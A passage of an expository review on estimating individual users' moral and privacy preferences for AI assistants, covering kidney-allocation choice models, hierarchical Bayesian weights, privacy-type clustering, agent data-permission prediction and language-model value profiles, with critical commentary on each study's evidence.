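Here $\sigma$ is the same curve as before, $\sigma(S)=1/(1+e^{-S})$, and $h_F$ is the editing rule for feature $F$. If every rule is a straight line, $h_F(x)=\beta_F x$, this is the ordinary linear model. A rule can also jump from 0 to 1 at the first child and stay flat afterwards, or level off gradually. It can have any shape that doesn't rise and then fall. For real participants, one feature in the model can also change the rules for the others, so years of life might matter only when a patient has no dependents.

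Cousins and colleagues compared this model with the usual alternatives on data from the two kidney studies and from five simulated people who followed rules like those from the interviews.

| Individual model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest, which combines many trees | 86% | 85% | 87% |
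| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Edited features, then combined | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The new model clearly helped with the simulated people, who were designed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts. With real people, it matched the linear model in one study and beat it by one percentage point in the other. Single decision trees did worst in every column, although their if-then branches look a lot like the explanations people gave.

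The gain may be small partly because most features had only three values. A threshold at the first child and a straight line from zero to two children differ only in where they place the middle value, so a linear model can approximate the threshold reasonably well. People also sometimes answer the same question differently on another day, which no model of this kind can predict.

For one participant in the first study, the new model scored 78%, the linear model 76% and the tree 70%. According to the new model, this person barely considered past crimes, gave more weight to the difference between no dependents and one than to the difference between one and two, and considered years of life only for patients without dependents. In the linear model, dependents and alcohol mattered most and crimes hardly at all, but the other patterns didn't appear. A user could check the new model's fuller description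 and object to it, though Cousins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users understand or trust such models.

The extra detail could also matter for cases outside the range of the training questions. If one patient has six children and another, otherwise identical, has one, a linear model with a weight of 0.5 per child predicts a 92% chance that the user will choose the first, while a threshold model predicts 50%. Two models with the same test score can therefore disagree sharply about a case that the test didn't include.

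### Do the weights apply outside the hospital?

In their paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues say that such models can predict a person's judgments about new dilemmas "in the same setting". This narrow claim is appropriate because none of the kidney studies tested a person's weights on a different kind of decision.

It isn't obvious how to apply weights estimated from kidney choices directly to other decisions. Suppose an assistant used the weight of 0.2 per year waited to decide whether to give up its user's place in a queue to someone who had waited ten minutes longer. Ten minutes is about 0.00002 of a year, so the extra wait would add only 0.000004 to the score, a negligible amount, although most people in a queue would think the ten minutes mattered. The builder would have to convert years on dialysis into minutes at a counter, and the kidney choices provide no information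 about the right rate.

The interviews suggest a deeper difficulty, because people valued the same feature for different reasons. Some gave priority to patients who had waited longest because their need was urgent, some because they had suffered longest, and some because it was fair to serve people in order. All of these people could have the same weight for waiting time in a kidney model. But only the last reason clearly applies to a post office queue, so they might behave quite differently there. Asking for a reason with each choice, as Exosoul's questionnaire does, might help to distinguish these reasons.

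Kidney choices are also between two strangers, and the participant gives up neither money nor time. Many of an assistant's decisions weigh someone else's interests against the user's own, such as whether to pay a carbon contribution or give up a slot. A model trained only on choices between strangers has no weight for the user's own convenience.

Features such as need, waiting time, responsibility for one's situation and personal sacrifice could describe cases in several domains. A researcher could estimate a person's weights on these features from medical choices, then run the cross-domain test on choices about queues and energy use, with the average person's weights as the baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues' dimensions are a step towards this, since a weight on privacy can apply to many dilemmas. But their method finds a new set of dimensions for each domain, and they tested moral dilemmas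 and films in separate experiments.

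## Combining group patterns with personal data

Choosing questions well is one way to manage with fewer answers than the kidney models needed. Hybrid profiles offer another by using other people's answers as evidence about a new user. If nearly everyone gives some weight to a stranger's urgent need, an assistant can reasonably expect its own user to do the same until the user's choices suggest otherwise.

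### Individual weights around a group average

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a hybrid model for the Moral Machine, where a typical session has only 13 dilemmas. In the game, 24 numbers describe each outcome, covering the 20 types of character and circumstances such as the traffic light. To reduce the number of weights to learn, Kim and colleagues first converted these numbers into 18 abstract dimensions, such as "old", "female" and "doctor". A choice to save an old man is then also evidence about how the person values old women.

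As in the kidney models, a person's weights on these dimensions determine the probability of each choice. But Kim and colleagues also assumed that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country or a culture, form a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of person $i$'s weights and $w^g$ is the group's average. $\Sigma^g$ describes how much each weight varies within the group and which weights tend to vary together. The program estimates all of these at once, so everyone's choices help to estimate the group's average, and that average helps to estimate each person's weights. This is called a hierarchical Bayesian model.

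For a single weight, the estimate is roughly a compromise between the group's average and what the person's own choices suggest. *PEBS* (2026), which applies the idea to people who rate language models' answers, gives the formula as

$$\hat{w} = \omega\, w_{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\, w_{\text{group}} \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau$ is the spread of the weight across people and $V$ is the square of the error in the person's own estimate.

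Suppose the group's average weight on some feature is 0.8, with a spread of 0.5, and a new user's few choices suggest a weight of 0 with an error of 1.0. Then

$$\omega = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+1.0^2} = 0.2 \qquad \hat{w} = 0.2\times 0 + 0.8\times 0.8 = 0.64$$

The user's choices are weak evidence, so the model's estimate stays close to the group's. If later choices still suggest 0 but the error has fallen to 0.25, $\omega$ rises to 0.8 and the estimate falls to 0.16. For two options that differ by one unit on this feature alone, the predicted probability of choosing the higher one drops from 65% to 54%. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so if it was 1.0 after eight choices, reaching 0.25 would take about 16 times as many, or 128.

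Pulling estimates towards the group average can reduce error even for unusual users. Suppose this user really does give the feature no weight. In the early stage, the model will on average still estimate their weight at 0.64, but the typical error of the combined estimate is about 0.67, compared with 1.0 if the model relied only on the user's own choices. With these numbers, the pull increases the typical error only for people whose weight is more than about 1.2 from the average, who make up between 1% and 2% of a bell-shaped population. The pull can still seem unfair because the model will tend to treat anyone with a minority view as closer to the majority than they are, and will keep doing so if they rarely correct the assistant.

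The links between weights in $\Sigma^g$ also let evidence about one weight change the estimate of another. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. Suppose the two weights have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.8. When the estimate for infants falls from 0.8 to 0.16, the estimate for pregnant women falls to about 0.29, even if the user has never faced a choice involving a pregnant woman.

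The same mechanism could in principle use a person's choices in one domain to predict their choices in another. If people who give up their place in a queue also tend to turn down the heating, a model that has learned this correlation could predict thermostat choices from queue choices. It could learn the correlation only from people who had answered questions in both domains, and the Moral Machine covers a single domain.

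### Eight choices to predict five

Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors and compared it with three benchmarks. For each person, the model learned from the first eight choices and predicted the other five.

| Model | Whose weights | What the weights apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | One set shared by everyone | Characters and circumstances |
| Benchmark 2 | One set shared by everyone | Abstract dimensions |
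| Benchmark 3 | Separate for each person, learned from that person alone | Abstract dimensions |
| Hierarchical model | Separate for each person, drawn around the group's average | Abstract dimensions |

As the sample grew from four people to 128, the hierarchical model and the two shared-weight benchmarks became more accurate. Benchmark 3 didn't improve, because it can't use one person's data to model another.

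Benchmark 2 is a no-person baseline, which most of the studies so far lack. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over benchmark 2 to individual differences, and its advantage over benchmark 3 to the group. They plot the accuracies but don't give exact numbers, so it is hard to compare the size of the personal contribution with other results.

Kim and colleagues also found that response times could provide personal data without extra effort from the user. The 1,727 American visitors they studied took longer over dilemmas when the model's prediction was close to 50%. A quick answer may therefore indicate that the person saw a large difference between the options, and Kim and colleagues plan to use response times when fitting the model. An assistant would have to allow for users who were slow because they were distracted.

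*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) tested the model on a German study in which 201 people drove a virtual car and had to choose whom to hit. The model predicted 82% of held-out choices and did better than using a single set of weights for everyone.

The German participants had also rated, from 1 to 7, general statements such as whether protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. Sivill averaged each person's ratings with the group's weights and used the result as that person's starting point. Accuracy rose to 85.5%, the highest in the study, although it varied a lot between test portions. This is one of the few direct signs that a short questionnaire can improve on group data and personal choices. But the statements and choices were about the same kind of dilemma, so a questionnaire on general idealism might help less.

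Sivill then applied the method to 20 more varied dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Sivill designed new features and refitted the model for these dilemmas, so the results do not show whether weights learned from driving dilemmas apply elsewhere. Designing the features was the hardest part. Accuracy improved as the number of features rose to seven and then declined, and with 11 features the model did not converge.

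### When people do not form a bell curve

The hierarchical model pulls its estimate of each person's preferences towards the group's average, which makes less sense if hardly anyone is near that average. For example, opinion on a moral question may split into two camps, or most people may give a feature little weight while a few give it a great deal. Sivill found that allowing more variation around the average improved accuracy significantly.

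Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, used simulated Moral Machine visitors to examine the problem. They gave the hierarchical model the group's true average and spread, plus eight choices from each person. It always outperformed a model that used only the person's own choices. But when the weights were skewed, it did worse than a neural network trained only on the group's choices, with no information about the individual.

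Adding each person's eight choices to the network made no significant difference. With so few choices per person, a better description of the group can therefore help more than personalisation. But the people were invented, and Wiedeman and colleagues expect personal data to matter more in groups whose members differ more.

One solution is to replace the single bell curve with several typical patterns. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) does this for a chatbot tutor with six teaching styles. Each student asks 24 questions and picks the better of two answers to each. The system learns a mixture of patterns from earlier students, uses it as the starting point for each new student, and then gives more weight to the patterns that fit that student's choices.

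Puech and colleagues measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the student's favourite. Compared with showing random pairs, their system removed between 44% and 48% of the avoidable shortfall. The best fixed profile for each student, chosen with hindsight, would have removed a little under twice as much. Language models simulated the students, and the choices were about teaching, so the result supports the method but provides little evidence about moral preferences.

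Other recent work uses the same basic idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a range of plausible positions for each user from a few examples, so the profile shows how uncertain it is. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) argues that every method for estimating individual preferences from such sparse data pulls the estimates towards some shared pattern. On this view, a builder with little data per user can choose the pattern and the strength of the pull, but can't avoid using a shared pattern.

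### Privacy types and the PisaRec recommender

A simpler approach is to assign each user to a type and then personalise within it. Privacy researchers have done this for decades. Alan Westin, who ran a long series of opinion surveys, divided people into fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. Later researchers mostly split the middle category. One scheme has five types, including "lazy experts", and another has six, including people with "nothing to hide".

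*Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society*, a 2022 study from the Exosoul programme, returned to three types of user: inattentive, attentive and solicitous. Its data came from an earlier study of a fitness app, with 444 items per user from a questionnaire and a simulator. Users had also classified themselves as privacy conservatives, unconcerned, fence-sitters or advanced users.

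The Exosoul researchers first trained a neural network to predict these self-assigned types from users' other answers. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random member of a type higher for that type than a random non-member. Guessing would score 0.5, and the network scored below 0.65 for all four types. They also found that 96% of users had a very similar user in a different self-assigned type. They concluded that people's self-assessments don't reflect their real privacy category.

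That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The answers and the self-assigned types clearly don't match well, but that doesn't show which of them is the real category. "Advanced user" could describe technical skill as easily as concern about privacy. Even if the labels were moderately informative, most people in a reasonably large sample would have at least one similar user with a different label.

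The researchers then grouped the users into three clusters with k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses an actual user as the centre of each cluster. The same network predicted membership of these clusters with AUCs of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.76.

The improvement mostly comes from the same circularity as the 98.7% in Exosoul's experiment with students. The researchers calculated the cluster labels from users' answers, whereas a self-assigned type may contain information that isn't in those answers. The scores show that the network can place a new user in a cluster without repeating the clustering, which is useful, but they aren't evidence that the clusters are more accurate than people's descriptions of themselves.

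PisaRec, the recommender that the researchers built on top of the clusters, faces a more meaningful test, because it has to predict individual settings. It finds the users in the same cluster whose known settings are most similar to the new user's, and combines their choices on the missing setting:

$$r_{u,s} = \bar{r}_u + \frac{\sum_v (r_{v,s} - \bar{r}_v)\,\text{sim}(u,v)}{\sum_v \text{sim}(u,v)}$$

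Here $r_{v,s}$ is 1 if neighbour $v$ allows setting $s$ and 0 if not, $\bar{r}$ is the share of settings a user allows overall, and sim is the similarity between two users.

Suppose the new user allows 40% of settings. One neighbour, with a similarity of 0.9, allows half of all settings and allows location tracking. Another, with a similarity of 0.6, allows 30% and refuses it. The score for location tracking is

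$$0.4 + \frac{0.9\times(1-0.5) + 0.6\times(0-0.3)}{0.9+0.6} = 0.58$$

Subtracting each neighbour's average stops someone who allows everything from having too much influence. PisaRec ranks the missing settings by this score and recommends the highest-ranked ones.

The test used new users and hid some of their settings. Precision is the share of recommended settings that matched the user's real ones, and recall is the share of the hidden settings that PisaRec found.

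| Share of settings already known | Best precision | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0.70 | below 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.73 |

More personal data clearly helped. But the figures are the best results across several numbers of neighbours and list lengths, and at 10% the best precision with three neighbours was only 0.52. The study also doesn't compare PisaRec with recommending the most popular settings to everyone, or with a version without clusters, so it doesn't show how much the user's own data or their type contributed.

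### Do general questions work best?

The privacy study's scores suggest that a long set of questions about fitness distinguishes users better than a compact set of general questions, although the study's main claim is the opposite. If that claim were right, a few broad questions could replace many narrow ones in building a general ethical profile.

| Questions compared | Set that gave the best clusters |
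|---|---|
| General, fitness-related and app-related | App-related |
| Only the privacy questions of each kind | Fitness-related |
| Five subsets of the general questions | Time spent on the questionnaire and simulator |

With the full question sets, the general questions produced looser clusters than either alternative. Adding six broadly worded questions from the app set, such as whether the company is trustworthy, improved the general set. The paper calls this combination the best solution, although the app-related questions alone scored better on both measures.

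The last row suggests that the scores are a poor guide, because the time someone takes to finish a questionnaire scored best even though it isn't a privacy preference. It probably did so because it consists of only three numbers, one of them the sum of the other two, and people form tight groups more easily on a few related numbers than on a hundred varied questions. A fairer test would use each set of questions in turn to predict the same hidden settings. Testing whether the results generalise would also require settings from something other than a fitness app.

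### Similar users and permissions for AI agents

More recently, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to AI agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 203 people to train an imaginary future assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. These decisions covered eight domains, including travel, finance and health. The researchers then predicted participants' decisions on questions they had held back.

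| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics and stated attitudes, with no past decisions | 66.9% |
| The same, plus decisions on one to four queries | 77.7% |
| Decisions of similar users | 83.3% |
| The user's full history, read by a language model | 84.4% |
| Full history and similar users together | 85.1% |

The first few queries helped most. The demographic model was less accurate than a program that approved every request, which would have scored 69% because users allowed 69% of the requests in the test data. But that program would also have approved every request that users wanted to refuse, while the demographic model approved about 31% of them.

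Adding similar users' decisions to the user's own history raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, although wrongful approvals fell from 17.9% to 15.2%. The researchers gave the language model only high-confidence predictions based on similar users' decisions, because including the rest lowered accuracy. The model still tended to follow these predictions when they were wrong.

The test was also easier than real use. Wu and colleagues kept only the "always share" and "never share" answers, roughly half of the total, and dropped those in which people wanted the assistant to ask again. The dropped answers probably include most of the difficult cases.

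Accuracy depended heavily on whether a user behaved consistently across domains. The model was right 98% of the time for one user, who allowed almost the same share of requests in every domain. It was right 49% of the time for another, who was generally happy to share data about travel, health and the home but not about finance, shopping or social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model saw more of this user's history from one set of domains and applied that pattern to the other.

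They nevertheless describe people's preferences as fairly consistent. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses their data, instead describes preferences as varying greatly between users and depending heavily on context for the same user. Both descriptions have support, because 46% of participants were mostly consistent across domains and the rest were less so. A hybrid profile that starts from one overall level of permissiveness will work well for mostly consistent users but may mispredict what the others want.

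Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *CIDER*. They showed 169 people situations in which someone might share sensitive information. For each situation, people accepted or rejected nine versions of the information, which differed in how much detail they gave and how easily a reader could identify the person concerned. Language models then predicted a user's decisions in a new situation, either with that user's earlier decisions or, as a baseline, without them.

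Giving a model a person's 54 decisions from six earlier situations improved its accuracy by up to 11.4 percentage points. The best model reached 72.5%, compared with about 50% for always predicting yes. Increasing the number of earlier situations from one to six raised that model's accuracy by 7.1 points, but only 1.4 of those points came after the fourth situation.

### Using data to repair a theory

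Data can also improve the theory that a profile starts from. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a method for finding principles that a simple moral model has missed. They used about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

The researchers started with a readable model that combined two kinds of moral theory. It gave each type of character a value, as a utilitarian might, and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, as a deontologist might. They also trained a neural network on the same dilemmas, with no theory built in, which was more accurate but gave no explanation for its predictions. They looked for the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, added a principle to the readable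 model and repeated the process.

The obvious alternative is to compare the readable model with people's actual answers. But answers contain noise. If $y$ is an answer, $f$ the true pattern and $g$ the readable model's prediction, then

$$E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise. The largest gaps between answers and predictions will often be flukes. In the largest one, 99% of 649 people appeared to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so, which suggests that something was wrong with the data for that one. The readable model had predicted 12% and the network 17%, so comparing the two models didn't flag the case.

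The comparison instead revealed real mistakes in the readable model. When a human was crossing illegally and an animal legally, the model often predicted that people would kill the human, because it added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally. Most people saved the human. The researchers therefore added a principle that humans come before animals, and later added others, including one that favours the young over the old.

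| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, plus contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The gain of 1.2 percentage points is small, but it was enough for the readable model to match the network. The process also suggested new effects, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 people. For example, participants choosing between a human and a dog were 11 to 28 percentage points less likely to save a criminal than any other human.

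All of these models describe a population. Neither the readable model nor the network has any information about who is answering, so 76.8% is a strong baseline for predicting answers to these dilemmas without personal data. A program that knew the majority's answer to every dilemma would have been right 80.4% of the time. The other 19.6% of choices went against the majority, and a personal profile could help predict them, although some are just noise.

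The method can't be applied in the same way to one user's answers, because the network needs too much data. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, the network outperformed the simple models only with more than about 100,000 decisions. But a builder could use data from a large population to correct the list of principles, then use a hierarchical model to estimate how much weight each user gives each principle.

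Later researchers have automated much of the work. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) replaced the purpose-built network with Centaur, a model already trained on many psychology experiments. They then used a language model to study the errors and revise the theory, which was written as a short computer program. Participants in the experiment used four experts' ratings to judge which of two imaginary products was better. After five rounds of revision, the best program fitted people's choices slightly better than Centaur did, on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

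This version is closer to individual profiles because everyone shares the program but each person has their own fitted parameters. The fit improved for every participant. But the language model was given the same choices that the researchers used to score its programs, so the result still needs to be tested on held-out data. None of the choices involved a moral question. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) continues this work on human cognition more broadly.

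## Describing users to a language model

Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both gave language models a user's past decisions to read. A language model can also take other descriptions of a person. The builder simply adds text to the model's instructions, so this approach needs no list of features. Suppose an assistant has to predict whether its user would give up a place in a queue. The text could take any of these forms:

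| Description | What the text might contain |
|---|---|
| Demographics | Woman, 34, university degree, not religious, votes centre-left |
| Theory scores | Care 4.2 out of 5, authority 2.1 out of 5 |
| Value profile | Helps when she can see the need; dislikes rules that nobody can explain |
| Demonstrations | Helped the clerk; left the fruit; did not donate to Wikipedia |

A value profile is a short text about a person's values. Another language model usually infers it from the person's earlier answers, called demonstrations. The profile is data-driven in that sense, although that model also relies on what it has learned about which values tend to go together.

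### Measuring what a description adds

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared three of these descriptions, leaving out theory scores. They split each person's ratings at random into two parts. One language model, the encoder, read the first part and wrote a bulleted list of values the person might hold. They instructed it to list general beliefs that could apply elsewhere, and allowed it to speculate as long as the list was exhaustive.

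A second model, the decoder, then read the profile and a new question, and gave a probability for each possible answer. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the second part of the other half's ratings. They trained further decoders in the same way on demographics, on demonstrations and on no personal information at all. The last of these is the no-person baseline, and the information in a description is the amount by which it lowers the log loss:

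$$I(\text{description}) = L(\text{no information}) - L(\text{description})$$

On OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, the decoder's loss was 0.987 with no information about the person, 0.870 with a value profile and 0.829 with up to 32 demonstrations. The profile reduced the loss by 0.117 and the demonstrations reduced it by 0.158, so the profile kept 74% of the information in the demonstrations. The decoder gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 37% with no information, 42% with the profile and 44% with the demonstrations.

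The same comparison on the study's four large datasets gave these accuracies:

| Description | OpinionQA (opinions) | Hate speech | DICES (toxic conversations) | ValuePrism (moral judgments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 59.2% |
| All demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% | not available |
| Value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Demonstrations | 62.3% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
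| Information kept by the profile | 74% | 76% | 71% | 94% |

Demonstrations did best throughout. Value profiles came second and demographics third, except on OpinionQA, where demographics narrowly beat the profiles. Political ideology explains most of that exception, since it alone raised accuracy to 59.2%. On hate speech, knowing only how important religion was to a person gave slightly better predictions (71.4%) than all 18 demographic facts together. Results on two smaller datasets were too noisy to rank the descriptions.

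The share of information kept may slightly overstate how much the profiles preserve because, according to the study's methods notes, the encoder read all the ratings in the first part, while the decoder saw at most 32 demonstrations, or 16 for DICES. A profile written from all of those ratings was about as useful to the decoder as eight raw answers on OpinionQA, and as four to eight on hate speech and DICES.

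The trained decoders were also well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. But this calibration depended on training. Among decoders with no training on the task, Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-following models usually got more answers right than raw pretrained ones but often had a worse log loss, because they were badly calibrated. If a builder only pastes a profile into a chatbot's instructions, any probabilities it gives may therefore be unreliable.

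### Grouping people by the profile that predicts them

Value profiles can also define clusters. Sorensen and colleagues randomly sampled 100 profiles from each dataset and calculated how well the decoder would predict each person's ratings under each profile. For a chosen number of clusters, their algorithm then searched for the set of profiles with the lowest total loss when each person was assigned the best profile in the set. A new person joins the cluster whose profile best predicts the ratings already collected from them.

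This resembles k-means, with prediction loss in place of distance. Unlike the Exosoul clustering, it doesn't require people to have answered the same questions, and it is tested on held-out ratings from new people, which avoids the circularity behind the 98.7% figure. The table shows how much of the information in the demonstrations the clusters kept.

| Dataset | Two clusters | Four clusters | Eight clusters | A profile for each rater |
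|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

The study's main text gives the two-cluster figure for OpinionQA as 51%, while its detailed results give the 56% shown here. Either way, two groups captured more than half of the usable information about people's opinions. One group was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative, although the algorithm had no access to anyone's politics. The DICES clusters cut across every demographic group and mainly separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who don't.

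Eight shared profiles beat a separate profile for each person on DICES and OpinionQA, probably because the two methods choose profiles differently. An individual profile is the encoder's first guess and is used without being checked, while a cluster's profile has already been shown to predict the person's known ratings. A builder could add a similar check for a single user by having a model write several profiles and keeping the one that best predicts answers the model hasn't read.

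### The raters in ValuePrism are not people

ValuePrism is the only one of the large datasets about moral judgments in general, and it has the strongest results. A value profile keeps 94% of the information and raises accuracy by 18 percentage points. The dataset is also hard to divide into groups, which might suggest that people's moral views are too varied to sort into types.

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built the dataset in *Value Kaleidoscope* from 31,000 short situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of an earlier moral model. For each situation, GPT-4, rather than a person, listed relevant values, rights and duties and labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on context. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Human reviewers then checked these values, rights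 and duties, and all three reviewers approved 91% of them.

The 2025 study treated each value, right or duty, such as "honesty", as a separate rater. The ratings for honesty are GPT-4's judgements of whether honesty supports various actions. The encoder can easily write a profile about honesty from negative ratings for lying, cheating and hiding a mistake. The 94% result shows that a language model can recognise a single value from its applications.

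A person is much harder to describe than a rater that represents a single value, right or duty. Someone who values honesty also values kindness and convenience, weighs them differently from day to day, and sometimes clicks the wrong button. The failure to find clusters is also much less surprising when the raters are about 4,500 different values, rights and duties, since there is no reason for efficiency, loyalty and the right to privacy to fall into eight groups. This failure is no evidence about whether people's moral judgments fall into groups. The order of the three descriptions therefore rests on human data about political opinions, hate speech and toxicity, which are related to morality but very different from questions about thermostats and queues.

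### Tests on people's moral choices

Studies of real people's moral choices are less encouraging. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) asked speakers of six languages to choose between two actions in dilemmas drawn from psychology and Reddit. Participants also completed the MFQ-2 and a questionnaire on cultural values, and wrote a short description of themselves. Kumar and Jurgens then used three small language models to predict each person's choices from one kind of information at a time.

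Moral foundation scores gave the best predictions, followed closely by people's self-descriptions, but neither did significantly better than chance. The paper still concludes that such information greatly improves performance. That is truer of the study's other tasks, such as naming the ethical principle behind a choice the model had already been given. Past answers were the most useful input there, and the only one that beat chance.

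The models had at most about eight billion parameters and no training on the task, so stronger ones might do better. But size may not be the only problem. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on kidney choices like those described earlier. Showing the models examples of one person's choices brought little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other choices. Simple statistical models fitted to the same examples did much better.

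This seems to conflict with the finding that demonstrations are the best description. The main difference is probably that Sorensen and colleagues' decoders had been trained on thousands of other people's ratings, from which they learned how answers to one question relate to answers to another. A model without that training has to infer the relationship from the examples alone, and logistic regression works better for a choice between two patients described by a few numbers. Language models should have more of an advantage when the situations are varied and described in words, where a fixed list of features works worst.

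Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found that theory scores can work better if the model receives only the relevant ones. They used 152 real people's scores on Schwartz's 19 values. For each request for advice, a classifier rated how relevant every value was, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplied this by the user's own score:

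$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

Here $u_v$ is the user's score for value $v$, relative to that user's average, and $r_v$ is the value's relevance. Suppose someone asks whether to accept a promotion in another city and leave an elderly parent behind. The user's scores are 0.9 for achievement, 0.4 for caring and −0.5 for tradition, with relevances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The products are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.25, so the instructions tell the model to emphasise achievement and caring and to give tradition less weight.

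Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the rank correlation between the user's priorities and the values expressed in the advice. It was 0.13 both with no personal information and with demographics. It rose to 0.29 with all 19 scores, to 0.37 with only the selected ones, and to 0.52 when they also fine-tuned the model for each value. The first four conditions came in the same order with a newer commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

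These correlations describe the advice, not users' choices, which the researchers say they weren't trying to predict. The correlations also rely on a language model's scoring. People who read the answers rated the targeted values at 4.62 out of 6 in the personalised ones and 4.44 in the ordinary ones, a difference few users would notice. Still, irrelevant scores evidently interfered with the model's answers, and a builder who uses theory scores to predict decisions could easily test the same kind of selection.

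### Simulated chief executives

A study of simulated executives appears to support theory scores more strongly. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) collected interviews, news articles and annual-report messages from 25 heads of drug and biotechnology companies. Software scored each executive's texts on the five moral foundations. The researchers then made four simulated versions of each executive and had every version complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

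| Information given to the model | Match with the scores from the executive's texts |
|---|---|
| Demographics | Little consistent match |
| Personal texts | Little consistent match |
| Demographics and foundation scores | Correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 on four foundations, 0.18 on authority |
| Personal texts and foundation scores | Weaker, for example 0.35 on fairness and 0.58 on purity |

Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that a theoretical framework makes simulated people more faithful and that raw text adds noise. But they measured faithfulness against scores that the software had produced, and the most successful version had those same scores in its instructions, so a model could have achieved a perfect correlation by copying them. The result shows that a model can partly follow a description of someone's moral foundations, though it largely failed to do so for authority.

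The comparison also puts the version that had only texts at a disadvantage, because its score depended on how closely its conclusions from an executive's speeches matched those of the scoring software. If the software was wrong about an executive and the language model was right, the model's score would have been lower. No executive answered the questionnaire, so there is no way to tell which was more accurate.

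The researchers then simulated 181 executives and asked each whether it would be acceptable to kill one person to save several. In an earlier study of 307 ordinary participants, people who cared more about harm and purity were less willing to accept the sacrifice. The simulated executives showed this pattern only weakly, if at all. When the researchers told the model to use one foundation at a time, the effect of the harm score was positive in some runs and negative in others. When the model used all five together, its answers were steadier, but the foundations explained at most 1.5% of the variation in them.

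Garzon-Vico and colleagues suggest that the weaker aversion to harm could reflect how executives really think. It could equally be a fault in the simulation. Answers from even a few real executives would help decide between these explanations. An assistant can make this check much more easily, because it can ask its user.

### Stereotypes and the model's own morals

A language model given a demographic description of a user may fill the gaps with a stereotype. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had language models judge moral dilemmas while playing people of different ages, countries and political views. Conservative characters gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones to care and fairness. This matches the average differences that questionnaires find, but many individuals differ from their group's average. A model relying on the stereotype would overestimate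 how much sanctity matters to a conservative user who cares little about it.

A group's name can even be a poor guide to the group's views. In *VALUEFLOW (2026)*, researchers used 5% of the data to build a value profile for each of 22 demographic groups in OpinionQA. On most dimensions, the profile predicted the group's most common answers better than the group's name did.

The model's own moral leanings are another source of error, since they affect every prediction that the description leaves open. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models rely on different moral foundations from a representative sample of people, and that the gap widens as models become more capable. More capable models may therefore write better profiles but start further from the typical user. A profile is most useful for contested dilemmas, but *The Pluralistic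 Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human judgments well where most people agreed and increasingly badly as agreement fell.

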